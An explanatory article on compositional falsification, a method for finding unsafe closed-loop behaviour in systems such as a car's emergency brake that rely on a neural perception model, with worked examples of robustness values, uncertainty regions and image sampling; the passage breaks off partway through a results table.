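# Compositional falsification: separating perception errors from closed-loop failures

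## What is falsification, and why are perception and control hard to test together?

Compositional falsification is a method for finding unsafe behaviour in machines that steer, brake or otherwise act on the output of a perception model. A perception model is a learned component that turns camera or other sensor data into statements about the world, such as "car ahead". The method first studies the machine's physics and control software with a simple stand-in for the perception model, to find the situations in which a wrong reading could affect safety. It then searches the real perception model for wrong readings in those situations only, and tests whether they cause unsafe behaviour in the complete machine.

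Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, then all at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). A longer journal version followed in 2019. Cyber-physical systems are systems in which software controls a physical process. The paper's test case, an automatic emergency brake for a car, is small enough to work through by hand.

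### An emergency brake as a closed loop

The brake's camera sends pictures to the perception model, a neural network that labels each one "car" or "no car". The label goes to the controller, the software that decides how to brake. The controller also receives the car's speed and, from radar with a range of 30 metres, the distance to whatever is in front. From these it works out the time left before a collision and switches between four modes. In safe mode it does nothing. In warning mode it leaves the braking to the driver, in braking mode it slows the car by itself, and in collision mitigation mode it brakes fully because a crash can no longer be avoided. Beyond 30 metres the radar gives no reading, so only a "car" label can put the controller into warning mode.

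Braking changes a car's speed, which changes where the car is a moment later and therefore what its camera records next. This cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, in which each action changes what the machine senses next, is called a closed loop. Testers cannot list the camera images in advance, because each image depends on how the controller responded to earlier ones. Recorded footage does not solve this problem, because the car in a recording drives the same way whether or not the classifier detects the obstacle.

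### From a requirement to a number

Falsification is the search for an input on which a system breaks a stated requirement. For the brake, an input consists of a starting speed, a starting distance and a sequence of camera pictures. At each step, a simulator computes the car's next state from its current state and the current input. The resulting record of speed, distance and so on over time is called a trace. A counterexample is a starting state and input sequence whose trace breaks the requirement. One counterexample is enough to show that the system can fail, because anyone can replay it. If the search finds none, that does not prove that the system is correct, because the search tries only finitely many of the vast number of possible inputs. Dreossi and colleagues accept this limit and do not expect a proof of correctness for systems with highly nonlinear dynamics or opaque components.

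The requirement has to be exact enough for a computer to check. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and in STL "the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero" becomes

G<sub>[0,T]</sub> (dist(t) > 0)

where G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment, and [0,T] is the time window from the start of the run to its end. The language also has an operator F for "eventually", along with "not", "and" and "until".

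STL assigns each trace a robustness value, the margin by which the trace satisfies the requirement (positive) or breaks it (negative). At a single instant, the robustness value of "dist > 0" is the distance itself. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value in the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. For the no-collision requirement, the robustness value is therefore the smallest distance during the run.

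Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a stationary car 45 metres ahead. To keep the arithmetic easy, its controller warns for one second and then brakes at a constant 4 metres per second squared. Braking to a stop takes 3.75 seconds and 28.1 metres. In run A, the classifier recognises the obstacle at once, so the warning starts immediately and braking begins with 30 metres left. In run B, the classifier misses the obstacle in every picture. The warning starts only when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres, so braking begins with 15 metres left.

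| Distance in metres after | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (obstacle recognised) | 45 | 30 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Run B (obstacle missed) | 45 | 30 | 15 | 2 | −7 | −12 | −13.1 |

The smallest distance in run A is 1.9 metres, so its robustness value is +1.9 and the requirement holds. In run B the value is −13.1, so run B is a counterexample. (The model doesn't simulate impact, so the car passes through the obstacle and the distance turns negative.) The result also depends on the requirement. If the car always had to stay more than 5 metres away, the value at each instant would be the distance minus 5, and run A would fail with a robustness value of −3.1.

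The time window matters in the same way. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 inside the window scores about +0.4, even though the car passes 120 shortly afterwards. A run that reaches 120.2 inside the window scores about −0.2 and counts as a violation.

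A signed margin is more useful to a search than a pass or a fail because it shows how close each run came to failing. Suppose the speed is fixed at 15 metres per second, the classifier is always right, and only the starting distance varies. A start at 60 metres scores +16.9, at 50 metres +6.9, at 45 metres +1.9 and at 43 metres −0.1, which is a crash. A pass/fail check would return identical passes for the first three, but their scores show that shorter starting distances reduce the margin. An optimiser, a program that looks for the input with the lowest score, automates this search. It simulates a run, computes the robustness value, uses the values so far to choose the next input, and stops at the first negative one. The classifier was right in the 43-metre run, and the crash happened because the controller warned for too long.

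Several tools automate this loop. Dreossi and colleagues used Breach, a Matlab toolbox by their co-author Donzé. According to its page at Verimag, a French laboratory, Breach can falsify STL requirements with various optimisation algorithms. A yearly competition compares such tools. Khandait et al. (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, explain that the tools typically search over starting configurations and time-varying inputs, measure how close each run comes to a violation, and stop when a run violates the requirement. Most optimisers in this field work without derivatives, because the nested minima and maxima in the robustness value give it kinks and misleading local minima. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model for the search instead, and on 14 of the competition's 21 requirements it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. They count simulations because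 running them takes most of the computing time.

### Why not search everything at once?

Camera pictures have too many possible values for an optimiser to treat them as just another input and search the whole brake at once. A colour picture of 1000 × 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and each number can take 256 values. A single frame therefore has 256<sup>1000×600×3</sup> possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. Without the camera, the brake has two inputs, a starting speed between 0 and 40 mph and a starting distance between 0 and 60 metres. A grid in steps of 1 mph and 1 metre covers those with 2,501 runs.

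Nearly all possible images are noise that no road will ever produce, and no formula separates the realistic ones from the rest. The robustness value is also little help in searching that space. If a few pixels in run A change but the labels stay the same, the braking doesn't change either, and the score stays at +1.9. When a label flips, the score jumps, but an optimiser that works by lowering the score has no way to detect beforehand that a flip is close.

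The simulations are also slow. To test a real perception model, a simulator has to generate sensor data at every moment of each run. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) timed this on driving software from two research vehicles. Their emergency-braking test took about 30 seconds per run in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and about 16 seconds in a simple simulator that skips the sensors and gives the software the true obstacle positions. A motorway lane change, tested with a different driving system and another pair of simulators, took 320 and 80 seconds. The emergency-braking system uses LiDAR, a laser scanner, so its times only indicate the scale for a camera classifier. A three-hour search in CARLA completed 360 emergency-braking runs on average, a seventh of the number in the coarse two-number grid above. The whole study took more than 27,000 simulations and about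 480 hours of computing.

Running every test in the fast simulator does not solve the problem. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of emergency-braking scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in CARLA, where 20% failed. Part of that gap comes from simplified vehicle physics rather than perception, and their figures do not separate the two. But a simulator that supplies perfect perception cannot produce run B.

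### Why not test the perception model by itself?

The faster alternative is to test the classifier without the car and the controller, on pictures with known answers. Developers routinely do this, counting false positives (a label of "car" where there is none) and false negatives (a missed car) and dividing the total by the number of test pictures to get an error rate. This needs no driving simulation, and testing thousands of pictures takes little time.

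A false positive or negative presupposes a correct answer, but Dreossi and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on a formal definition of correctness for a learned component. The requirement "no collision" is easy to write down for a brake. Nobody has an equivalent formula over 1.8 million pixel values that identifies the pictures containing a car, and if somebody did, there would be no need to train a network. People can label pictures one at a time, but some are hard to label, such as when only a bumper shows behind a van or the car is a photograph on a billboard.

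Detectors that report positions have the same problem. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) follow common practice and count an object as found if the detector places it within 2 metres of its true centre. A detection that is 2.1 metres off therefore counts as a complete miss, although, as they note, real driving software might cope with it well.

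Even when everyone agrees on the correct answer, the number of wrong answers is a poor measure of danger. In run A, if the camera takes ten pictures a second and the warning stays on once triggered, a classifier that misreads only the first picture delays braking by a tenth of a second. The car then travels 1.5 metres further and stops with 0.4 metres to spare. If the classifier misreads the first two pictures, the car hits the obstacle. If it misreads the first and the seventh, the error rate is the same, but the car stops safely because the warning is already on by the seventh picture.

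Standard scores for detectors ignore how dangerous an error is. Kaul and colleagues give the example of recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, which falls by the same amount whether the detector misses a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane or a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They instead estimated the effort that each error would demand. For a missed object, they computed the hardest braking needed to avoid it, and for a phantom object, the speed that the car would lose by braking unnecessarily. They applied this to three detection systems on two public collections of recorded driving, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. The measure also changed how the systems ranked. On one collection, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT, about 40,200 against 36,200, but their estimated total speed loss was a third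 lower.

Their scores are a clear improvement on counting, but they come from recordings, without a controller. Roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical in that collection were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore offer the scores as a way to pick candidates for closer study, not as a substitute for closed-loop testing.

A perception model has no standard of its own for judging its errors, but in the closed loop a tester can check whether the car hits something, whatever the right label for an image may be. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a testing toolkit built on this principle, which judges perception only through a requirement on the whole system. In one experiment, a simulated car had to change lanes around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The search varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle,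 and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found a scene in which the vehicle behind the cones was orange. The network failed to detect the cones against it, so the car began the lane change too late and crashed. A table of error rates would have included some missed cones, but only the closed-loop test showed that these particular misses, at that distance and speed, lead to a collision.

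Testing the emergency brake in a closed loop gives meaningful results, but it is slow and the input space is too large to cover. Testing the classifier alone is fast but cannot distinguish a fatal error from an irrelevant one. Compositional falsification is meant to find which perception errors, in which situations, make the whole system unsafe. It first runs simulations that need little compute, with perception that is always right and then always wrong, to decide where to test the classifier closely. It then runs the full closed loop only on the errors it finds there.

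## How is the region found where perception errors could matter?

Dreossi and colleagues give the method as Algorithm 1 in their paper. It takes a model of the complete system, M, and a requirement, φ (phi). For the emergency brake, M is the simulated car with its controller and real classifier, and φ is "no collision". U is the set of all inputs, meaning every combination of starting speed, starting distance and camera pictures. The line numbers below are from the paper, "ml" is the perception model, "¬" means "not", and "∖" means "without".

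| Line | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Replace ml with a perception model that is always right | M+ |
| 3 | Sort the inputs into those on which M+ meets φ and those on which it breaks φ | U<sup>+</sup><sub>φ</sub> and U<sup>+</sup><sub>¬φ</sub> |
| 4 | Replace ml with a perception model that is always wrong | M− |
| 5 | Sort the inputs in the same way for M− | U<sup>−</sup><sub>φ</sub> and U<sup>−</sup><sub>¬φ</sub> |
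| 6 | Take the inputs that are safe under M+ and remove those that are also safe under M− | U<sub>rou</sub> = U<sup>+</sup><sub>φ</sub> ∖ U<sup>−</sup><sub>φ</sub> |
| 7 | Search ml for pictures that it misreads in the situations in U<sub>rou</sub> | U<sup>ml</sup> |
| 8 | Run M, with ml back in place, on the inputs from line 7 and keep the failures | U<sup>ml</sup><sub>¬φ</sub> |
| 9 | Report the failures from lines 3 and 8 | U<sup>+</sup><sub>¬φ</sub> ∪ U<sup>ml</sup><sub>¬φ</sub> |

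U<sub>rou</sub> is the region of uncertainty, the set of situations in which perception appears to determine whether the car crashes. The steps up to line 6 find this region without using any camera images.

### Two stand-ins for the classifier

A simulator has to track the obstacle's true position to compute the distance to it, so a perfect classifier for simulated runs can look up whether an obstacle is ahead and output "car" or "no car". M+, the perfect-perception model, replaces the neural network in the original system M with this rule. M−, the always-wrong model, uses the same rule with the two labels swapped. The controller and the car's physics are the same as in M. For M+, Dreossi and colleagues also assume that the radar measures distances exactly.

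Since neither rule looks at a picture, the pictures drop out of the input. Two numbers remain, the starting speed and the starting distance.

Every run of this test has a stationary car as the obstacle, so M+ always outputs "car" and M− always outputs "no car". The test therefore never includes a phantom car, one detected on an empty road. Studying phantoms would require a different scenario, such as an empty road ahead and another vehicle close behind, and a requirement that needless braking could violate.

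Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, describe M+ as an optimistic abstraction (a deliberately simplified version) of the perception model and M− as a pessimistic one. A real classifier is right at some moments and wrong at others, and the hope is that its effect on the car falls between these two extremes.

### Mapping the safe starting points

The validity domain of a requirement is the set of inputs on which the system satisfies it. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* defines it by taking all the traces the system can produce in its environment, keeping those that satisfy the requirement, and then keeping only the part of each that describes the environment. For the brake, that part consists of the starting speed and distance, because the obstacle doesn't move. If it did, its speed over time would also be part of the input, and the map would need more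 dimensions.

An exact validity domain can't be computed for a model like this, because speed and distance vary continuously and each simulation tests only one combination. One can approximate it by simulating many starting points, marking each as safe or unsafe, and assuming that the points in between behave like their neighbours. Dreossi and colleagues do this with Breach, the toolbox that also runs their search for counterexamples. Breach uses only the pass or fail result for the map and the robustness value for the search in line 8. On a grid in steps of 1 mph and 1 metre, the two maps together would take 5,002 runs.

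### Subtracting one map from the other

The simplified brake from the worked example, which warns for one second and then slows the car at 4 metres per second squared, is easy enough to map with a formula. At a speed of v metres per second, the car covers v metres during the warning and v²/8 metres while braking. It therefore needs v + v²/8 metres from the moment the warning starts. Under M+, the warning starts immediately, at the starting distance d. Under M−, it starts when the radar detects the obstacle, which happens at 30 metres, or at d if the car starts closer than that. The robustness values for "no collision" are then

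M+: d − (v + v²/8)

M−: min(d, 30) − (v + v²/8)

where min(d, 30) is the smaller of the two numbers. Four starting points give these results:

| Start | Value under M+ | Value under M− | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph), 45 m | +22.5 | +7.5 | safe under both |
| 14 m/s (31 mph), 45 m | +6.5 | −8.5 | region of uncertainty |
| 16 m/s (36 mph), 45 m | −3 | −18 | unsafe even with perfect perception |
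| 8 m/s (18 mph), 25 m | +9 | +9 | safe under both |

The last row has the same value twice because the car starts within radar range, where the camera isn't used. The two formulas are identical for any start below 30 metres, so the region of uncertainty can only lie above that distance. It contains the starts for which v + v²/8 is at least 30 but less than d. The distance needed reaches 30 metres at 12 metres per second (about 27 mph), so the radar alone is enough below that speed.

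On a chart with starting speed from 0 to 40 mph along the bottom and starting distance from 0 to 60 metres up the side, a curve rises from the lower left corner to 57.9 metres at 40 mph. Every start below the curve ends in a crash under both models, and these starts cover 37% of the chart. Above the curve, starts below 27 mph are safe under both models and cover 54%. The remaining 9%, above the curve and to the right of 27 mph, is the region of uncertainty. It is a wedge that spans 30 to 60 metres at 27 mph and narrows to a height of about two metres at 40 mph.

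For this simple brake, the wedge is exactly the region where perception errors could matter. The warning always starts at some distance between min(d, 30) and d, so the robustness value lies between the values given by the two formulas. If both are positive, the car won't crash, and if both are negative, it will, whatever the classifier outputs. This holds because an earlier warning never does harm here and the warning stays on once triggered. For a controller where an occasional misreading could be worse than a constant one, the region might miss some dangerous starting conditions.

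Sampling locates the edge of the region only approximately. On the 1 mph grid, a run from 31 metres is safe under M− at 26 mph but fails by 0.3 metres at 27 mph. The true edge is at 26.8 mph, but the grid results only place it between 26 and 27 mph. An engineer can simulate extra points along the edge or count the whole gap as part of the region. Counting the whole gap means testing some images unnecessarily, but it leaves out fewer dangerous starts.

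The region also depends on the requirement. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* uses the same braking system as an example but requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle. With that margin, the simple brake would start to need perception at 11.5 metres per second instead of 12.

### What an engineer does with each kind of start

Two maps with two possible results each allow four combinations, and each calls for different work.

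If a start is unsafe even with perfect perception, the cause is the controller or physical limits. In the table above, the car that starts at 16 metres per second needs 48 metres to stop and has 45, so a better classifier could not help. The car travels 16 of those 48 metres during the warning, so a controller that braked at once would stop it in 32. From some other starts in this group, no controller could avoid a collision. At 40 mph, even hard braking at 9 metres per second squared, roughly what good tyres manage on a dry road, takes 18 metres, so a car that starts 5 metres from the obstacle will hit it. An engineer can only make such situations rarer, for example by having the car drive more slowly where its view is short.

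Starts that are safe under both models need no image tests for this requirement, but they may need them for another requirement, such as a limit on how abruptly the car brakes.

Starting conditions that are safe under M+ and unsafe under M− form the region of uncertainty, where the image search takes place. Before the search, an engineer might use the two maps to check, without any images, whether the region can be made smaller. For the simple brake, a radar with a range of 40 metres would raise the speed at which perception starts to matter from 27 to 32 mph, and a range of 58 metres would remove the region.

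The remaining combination is a start that is safe only when perception is wrong. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* treats this group as empty, since it expects the safe set under M+ to contain the safe set under M−. That is plausible for most brakes, but a badly designed controller can violate this assumption. Suppose the controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a warning from the camera, but at 8 without any warning when the radar detects an obstacle that the camera has missed. A car that starts at 15 metres per second, 40 metres away, then needs 43.1 metres to stop if the classifier recognises the obstacle, so it crashes. If the classifier misses the obstacle, the car brakes hard at 30 metres and stops with almost 16 metres to spare. The fault lies in the gentle braking, and a better classifier would make this car crash more often. Line 6 does not look for such starts,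 but an engineer who has both maps can find them by subtracting in the opposite order, without computing another map.

### The region in the Simulink brake

Dreossi and colleagues modelled their brake in Simulink, a Matlab program for building models from connected blocks. Their car has a four-speed automatic transmission and a controller with four modes. They mapped the validity domain of "no collision" under M+ and under M−, over the same ranges of speed and distance as in the chart above, and coloured in the region where the two domains differ.

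The camera matters only beyond radar range, so Dreossi and colleagues restrict the second analysis to starting distances of 30 metres or more. At shorter distances, the classifier makes no difference. For example, when the car starts 4.88 metres away, it crashes at every starting speed between 4 and 40 mph.

Their region lies at somewhat lower speeds than the wedge of the simple brake. They picked candidates from it such as 25 mph at 40 metres and 24 mph at 35 metres, and faster ones such as 31 mph at 56 metres. The simple brake would avoid a collision from the two slower starts with any classifier, because it needs only 26.8 metres to stop from 25 mph and the radar provides that much. The Simulink car needs more room, and cannot stop from 4 mph within 4.88 metres, while the simple brake needs 2.2 metres. Where the region begins therefore depends on details of the gearbox and the braking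 modes, so an engineer has to map it again whenever one of them changes.

A point in the region is only a candidate failure. The always-wrong model fails there because it misses the obstacle in every picture, but a real classifier may easily recognise a car at 40 metres.

### From a candidate to a confirmed failure

The classifier takes a picture as input, but the region is a set of speeds and distances, so line 7 first has to translate the region into pictures. The distance determines how large the obstacle appears, while the car's speed has no effect on a single picture. The image search therefore needs only pictures of a car at the distances that occur in the region, which are between 30 and 60 metres for the simple brake. Dreossi and colleagues wrote their own program to generate such pictures and collect the ones that the classifier misreads.

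The method then translates in the other direction, from pictures to starting conditions. Suppose the classifier misreads a picture of a car 45 metres away. The picture is compatible with any starting speed, but at 45 metres only speeds between 27 and 34 mph lie inside the simple brake's region. At lower speeds the braking car stops in time despite the error, and at higher speeds it crashes even if the classifier is right. The misread picture and that range of speeds together form the target for line 8.

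In line 8, Breach runs the original system M on these targets. The real network labels the pictures, the controller receives the labels, and the robustness value of the run shows whether the car hit the obstacle. Every counterexample from this step is therefore a run of the original system in the simulator. A coarse grid or a poor stand-in for the classifier can misdirect the image search or make it miss failures, but it cannot produce a false alarm, because the final run uses neither the maps nor the stand-ins.

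The guarantee is weaker for the other set that line 9 reports, the inputs that fail under M+, which uses the perfect stand-in. With the simple brake, these inputs also fail in M, because a car that crashes with perfect perception would crash with any classifier. This does not hold for the controller that brakes too gently after a warning. The start at 15 metres per second and 40 metres crashes under M+, but the real car would stop safely if its classifier missed the obstacle throughout. Replaying each input that fails under M+ once in M shows whether it fails there too.

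The guarantee also applies only to the simulation. A counterexample is an actual run of the model, but whether a real car would crash in the same situation depends on how well the model represents the car, the road and the camera.

### When the candidate proves harmless

Algorithm 1 describes one round of the method. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* turns it into a loop between two programs, one that analyses the whole system and one that analyses the perception model. The system-level program sends the region to the perception-level program, which returns the errors it finds. The system-level program then checks whether any of them lead to a violation. If one does, the search has found a counterexample. If not, the system-level program revises the region and sends it back. The loop ends when the programs have proved or disproved the requirement, or when time or computing power runs out.

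A proof requires the image analysis to find no errors and the system-level program to prove that no counterexample exists, not just fail to find one.

The paper gives no rule for revising the region. Removing a starting point after one harmless replay would be a mistake, because a replay tests only one particular sequence of pictures. In the simple brake's run from 15 metres per second and 45 metres, misreading the first picture did no harm, but misreading the first two caused a crash. If an engineer removed this starting point after the harmless replay, the search would miss the crash.

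The robustness value helps an engineer decide whether to keep searching from the same start. If a replay ends at +0.4, the engineer might look for a slightly worse sequence of errors, but might move on if it ends at +20. Even a large margin doesn't rule out a start, because a classifier that misread every picture would still cause a crash from any start in the region. Ruling it out would require evidence of which sequences of errors the classifier can actually produce there.

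### Doing without one or both maps

The second map is optional. Dreossi and colleagues note that the method also works without lines 4 to 6, in which case the region of uncertainty is the entire safe set under M+. They use this shorter variant in an introductory example, where they take the range of distances in the safe set and generate pictures of obstacles only within that range.

The shorter variant saves half of the mapping runs, and nobody has to define "always wrong". For a classifier with two labels, that means the opposite label, but a detector that reports positions can be wrong in countless ways, and the worst one is not obvious. The shorter variant also cannot overlook a start because M− happened to be safe there.

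For the simple brake, searching the whole safe set under M+ means covering 63% of the chart, compared with 9% for the region of uncertainty. An engineer who knows that the camera matters only beyond 30 metres can discard every start below that distance, which leaves 43%. The other starts that can be discarded are those where a slow car stops safely on radar alone, but finding them requires a model of what happens when the camera fails.

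The case for M− depends on the system, as the two published versions of the work illustrate. The first appeared at the NASA Formal Methods conference in 2017 and the second in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2019, with the same title and an almost identical abstract. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* refers readers to the conference paper for details of the Simulink brake. The journal version also covers a second brake, which Dreossi and colleagues had already described in an extended 2017 version of the paper. This brake runs in a driving simulator from the online education company Udacity. A neural network decides whether each camera picture shows a cow on the road, and the car brakes when the answer is yes.

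For the cow brake, the search ran directly over the network's input pictures, without using either map. M− would have added little. The car has no radar to fall back on, so with the cow in view an always-wrong network would never trigger the brake, and the car would hit the cow from any distance and at any speed. The safe set under M− would therefore be practically empty, and subtracting it from the safe set under M+ would remove almost nothing.

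## How are misread images found, and which of them caused a crash?

An engineer searching the region of uncertainty for misread pictures needs a program that can draw a car at a chosen distance and a way to choose which drawings to test. Dreossi and colleagues built both tools for their emergency brake and tried them on two image classifiers. The work dates from 2017 to 2019, and the classifiers were general-purpose models that already belonged to an earlier generation, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about the detectors in current cars.

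### Reducing a picture to three numbers

The program starts from a picture of a desert road and pastes a car onto it. Three numbers, each from 0 to 1, describe the result: the car's lateral position x, its distance z and the brightness b of the picture. Every picture therefore corresponds to a point in a cube with sides of length 1. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close to the camera, in a dark picture. At (1, 0, 0) it is on the right, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away, in a bright picture. The function γ (gamma) turns a point into a picture, so the search varies three numbers instead of 1.8 million.

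A pasted car looks realistic only if its size fits its distance. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) describes a closely related generator that uses the vanishing point, the spot on the horizon where the edges of a straight road appear to meet. As the distance parameter rises, the generator moves the car towards this point and shrinks it without changing its proportions. In correct perspective, a car 80 metres away looks half as tall as the same car at 40 metres.

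The generator puts a car in every picture, so "no car" is always the wrong label. Nobody has to label the pictures by hand or write a formula for what a car looks like. But the search can only find missed cars, not cars detected on an empty road. It also covers only scenes that the three numbers can describe, so it never tests fog or a cyclist.

The distance parameter connects a picture to the region of uncertainty. Dreossi and colleagues defined this connection by hand. They give no formula for it, but all four pairs of values in their paper fit

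distance in metres = 200 × z

so a car at 40 metres has z = 0.2, and one at 56 metres has z = 0.28. The distances that matter in their brake, between 30 and 60 metres, correspond to values of z from 0.15 to 0.30. Lateral position and brightness have no counterpart among the starting conditions, so the search can choose them freely. For a candidate start of 25 mph at 40 metres, it looks for values of x and b that make the classifier miss a car at z = 0.2.

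The journal version notes that a simulator or image renderer can supply this connection, because it already has the position of every object. VerifAI, the same group's later toolkit, relies on simulation in this way.

### Spreading the test pictures evenly

Even with three numbers, the program can test only some of the possible pictures. A regular grid with ten values per axis gives 1,000 pictures but only ten different distances. If the ten values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring distances are 22 metres apart, and only one distance, 44.4 metres, lies between 30 and 60 metres.

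Random points avoid this repetition but leave gaps. When 1,000 random points fall in the cube, divided into 1,000 equal boxes, about 37% of the boxes stay empty on average, while others contain several points.

Low-discrepancy sequences spread points more evenly than random sampling does. The discrepancy of a box is the difference between the share of the points that fall inside it and the share of the cube's volume that it occupies. If a box holds 20% of the points and 15% of the volume, its discrepancy is 0.05. The discrepancy of the whole set of points is the largest value over all boxes, and a low-discrepancy sequence keeps it small.

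One such method, the Halton sequence, finds the nth point by writing n in a different base for each axis, reversing the digits and placing them after "0." to make a fraction. With base 2 for lateral position, base 3 for distance and base 5 for brightness, 6 is written as 110, 20 and 11 for the sixth point. Reversing the digits gives 0.011, 0.02 and 0.11 in those bases, which are 3/8, 2/9 and 6/25.

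| Point | x (lateral) | z (distance) | b (brightness) | Distance in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 133.3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 3/5 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 4/5 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 1/25 | 155.6 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 6/25 | 44.4 |

Each new point lands in one of the larger remaining gaps along every axis. Of the first six points, only the sixth lies between 30 and 60 metres. That band takes up 15% of the cube and now holds 16.7% of the points, so its discrepancy is already down to 0.017.

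Lattice sampling uses a simpler rule. If the total number of points is N, the point with number i is

(i/N, frac(i√2), frac(i√3))

where "frac" keeps only the digits after the decimal point. Other irrational numbers can replace the two square roots. With N = 1,000, the sequence starts with (0.001, 0.414, 0.732), (0.002, 0.828, 0.464) and (0.003, 0.243, 0.196). The car moves slowly from left to right while its distance jumps from 83 to 166 to 49 metres and the brightness jumps as well. Because √2 and √3 are irrational, no distance or brightness ever repeats.

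An engineer who uses a lattice has to choose the number of points, N, in advance, because stopping after the first 100 of 1,000 would leave nine tenths of the road's width untested. With a Halton sequence, the engineer can stop at any time or add points if the first batch is too small.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues used 1,000 Halton points to compare two detectors on pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet, a network designed for driving, was generally confident and placed the car accurately, but it had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO, a general-purpose detector, became less confident and less accurate as the car got farther away, and it had a blind area on the far left. Neither detector was connected to a controller, so the experiment could not show whether these blind spots would cause a crash.

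Neither sampling rule takes the network's answers into account. The same paper offers an alternative that does, for cases where covering the whole space takes too many pictures. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the network's score for an untested picture from the scores of tested ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The next picture to test is the one with the lowest value of

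μ − √β × σ

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and β is a constant that controls how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose √β is 2. A picture with a predicted score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.4, while one with a predicted score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 0.1. The program tests the picture with the higher predicted score, because its true score could be much lower.

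### An approximation that predicts the misses

After sampling, the engineer has a cloud of points, each marked as a recognised or a missed car. Probably none of them lies at exactly 40 metres. To predict what the network does between the samples, Dreossi and colleagues build an approximate classifier, a simple function that takes the three numbers and returns a label without drawing a picture or running the network. Their Algorithm 2 works as follows:

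1. Choose points in the cube, draw the picture for each, and record the network's label.
2. Interpolate between the labelled points, which gives a prediction for every point in the cube.
3. Choose a new set of test points and compare the predictions with the network's labels there.
4. If the share of disagreements is at most ε (epsilon), a limit that the user sets, stop. Otherwise add more points to those from step 1 and repeat.

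As a one-dimensional example, suppose a car stands in the middle of the road in a dark picture, and the network recognises it at 30 metres (label 1) but misses it at 50 metres (label 0). Linear interpolation between these labels gives 0.75 at 35 metres, 0.5 at 40 metres and 0.25 at 45 metres. If values below 0.5 count as a miss, the approximation predicts misses beyond 40 metres. If the network actually misses the car from 34 metres onwards, a test point at 37 metres would disagree with the approximation, and adding that point to the labelled samples would move the predicted boundary closer to the true one.

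The test points in step 3 must be new. A linear interpolation passes through its own data, so its error on the points from step 1 would be zero however badly it predicted other points.

A disagreement can waste a replay, if the approximation predicts a miss that the network doesn't make, or hide a real miss.

### What the two classifiers missed

Dreossi and colleagues applied this to AlexNet, from 2012, and the more recent Inception-v3. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of many kinds of object, and neither was made for driving. For each network, they sampled 1,000 points with the lattice method, then tested the approximation on 300 random points.

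The approximation of AlexNet disagreed with the network 26 times, an error rate of 0.0867, and the approximation of Inception-v3 disagreed 52 times, a rate of 0.1733. These are not the error rates of the networks themselves. Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars than AlexNet did, although its approximation was wrong twice as often. With a limit of ε = 0.1, Algorithm 2 would have accepted the approximation of AlexNet and taken more samples of Inception-v3.

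The figures also cover the whole cube, which extends to 200 metres. Only about 45 of 300 random test points would fall between 30 and 60 metres, the range that matters for the brake, so the approximation could be considerably better or worse there. Similarly, only about 150 of the 1,000 samples are in that range. Sampling only the distances in the region of uncertainty, as Algorithm 1 prescribes, would have put all 1,000 there.

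AlexNet mostly recognised cars in either of the two lanes, near the left or right end of the lateral range, and tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. For dark pictures with b = 0.2, the approximation predicted misses at lateral positions between 0.4 and 0.5. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's training data may have contained too few pictures of cars in the middle of the road, but they did not test this.

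Inception-v3 misread the picture at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589) but labelled the surrounding pictures correctly. The misread picture has medium brightness and shows a car on the left, very close to the camera. Its coordinates match the 58th point of a 300-point lattice built with the square roots given above, although the paper gives the number of samples as 1,000. Dreossi and colleagues credit lattice sampling with finding this isolated failure, which a coarse grid could easily have missed.

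### Which misses crashed the Simulink car

The replays used AlexNet. Dreossi and colleagues began with the candidate at 25 mph and 40 metres. That distance fixes z at 0.2, and the approximation indicates a blind spot around the middle of the road in dark images. They therefore generated the image γ(0.5, 0.2, 0.2) and used it to test the complete braking system with the real network. The car crashed, with a robustness value of −24.60.

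The researchers report five more replays from the region of uncertainty. They also report two controls, in which they moved the car to the side of the road and changed nothing else.

| Start | Lateral position x | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | 0.5 | −24.60 | crash |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 0.5 | −23.86 | crash |
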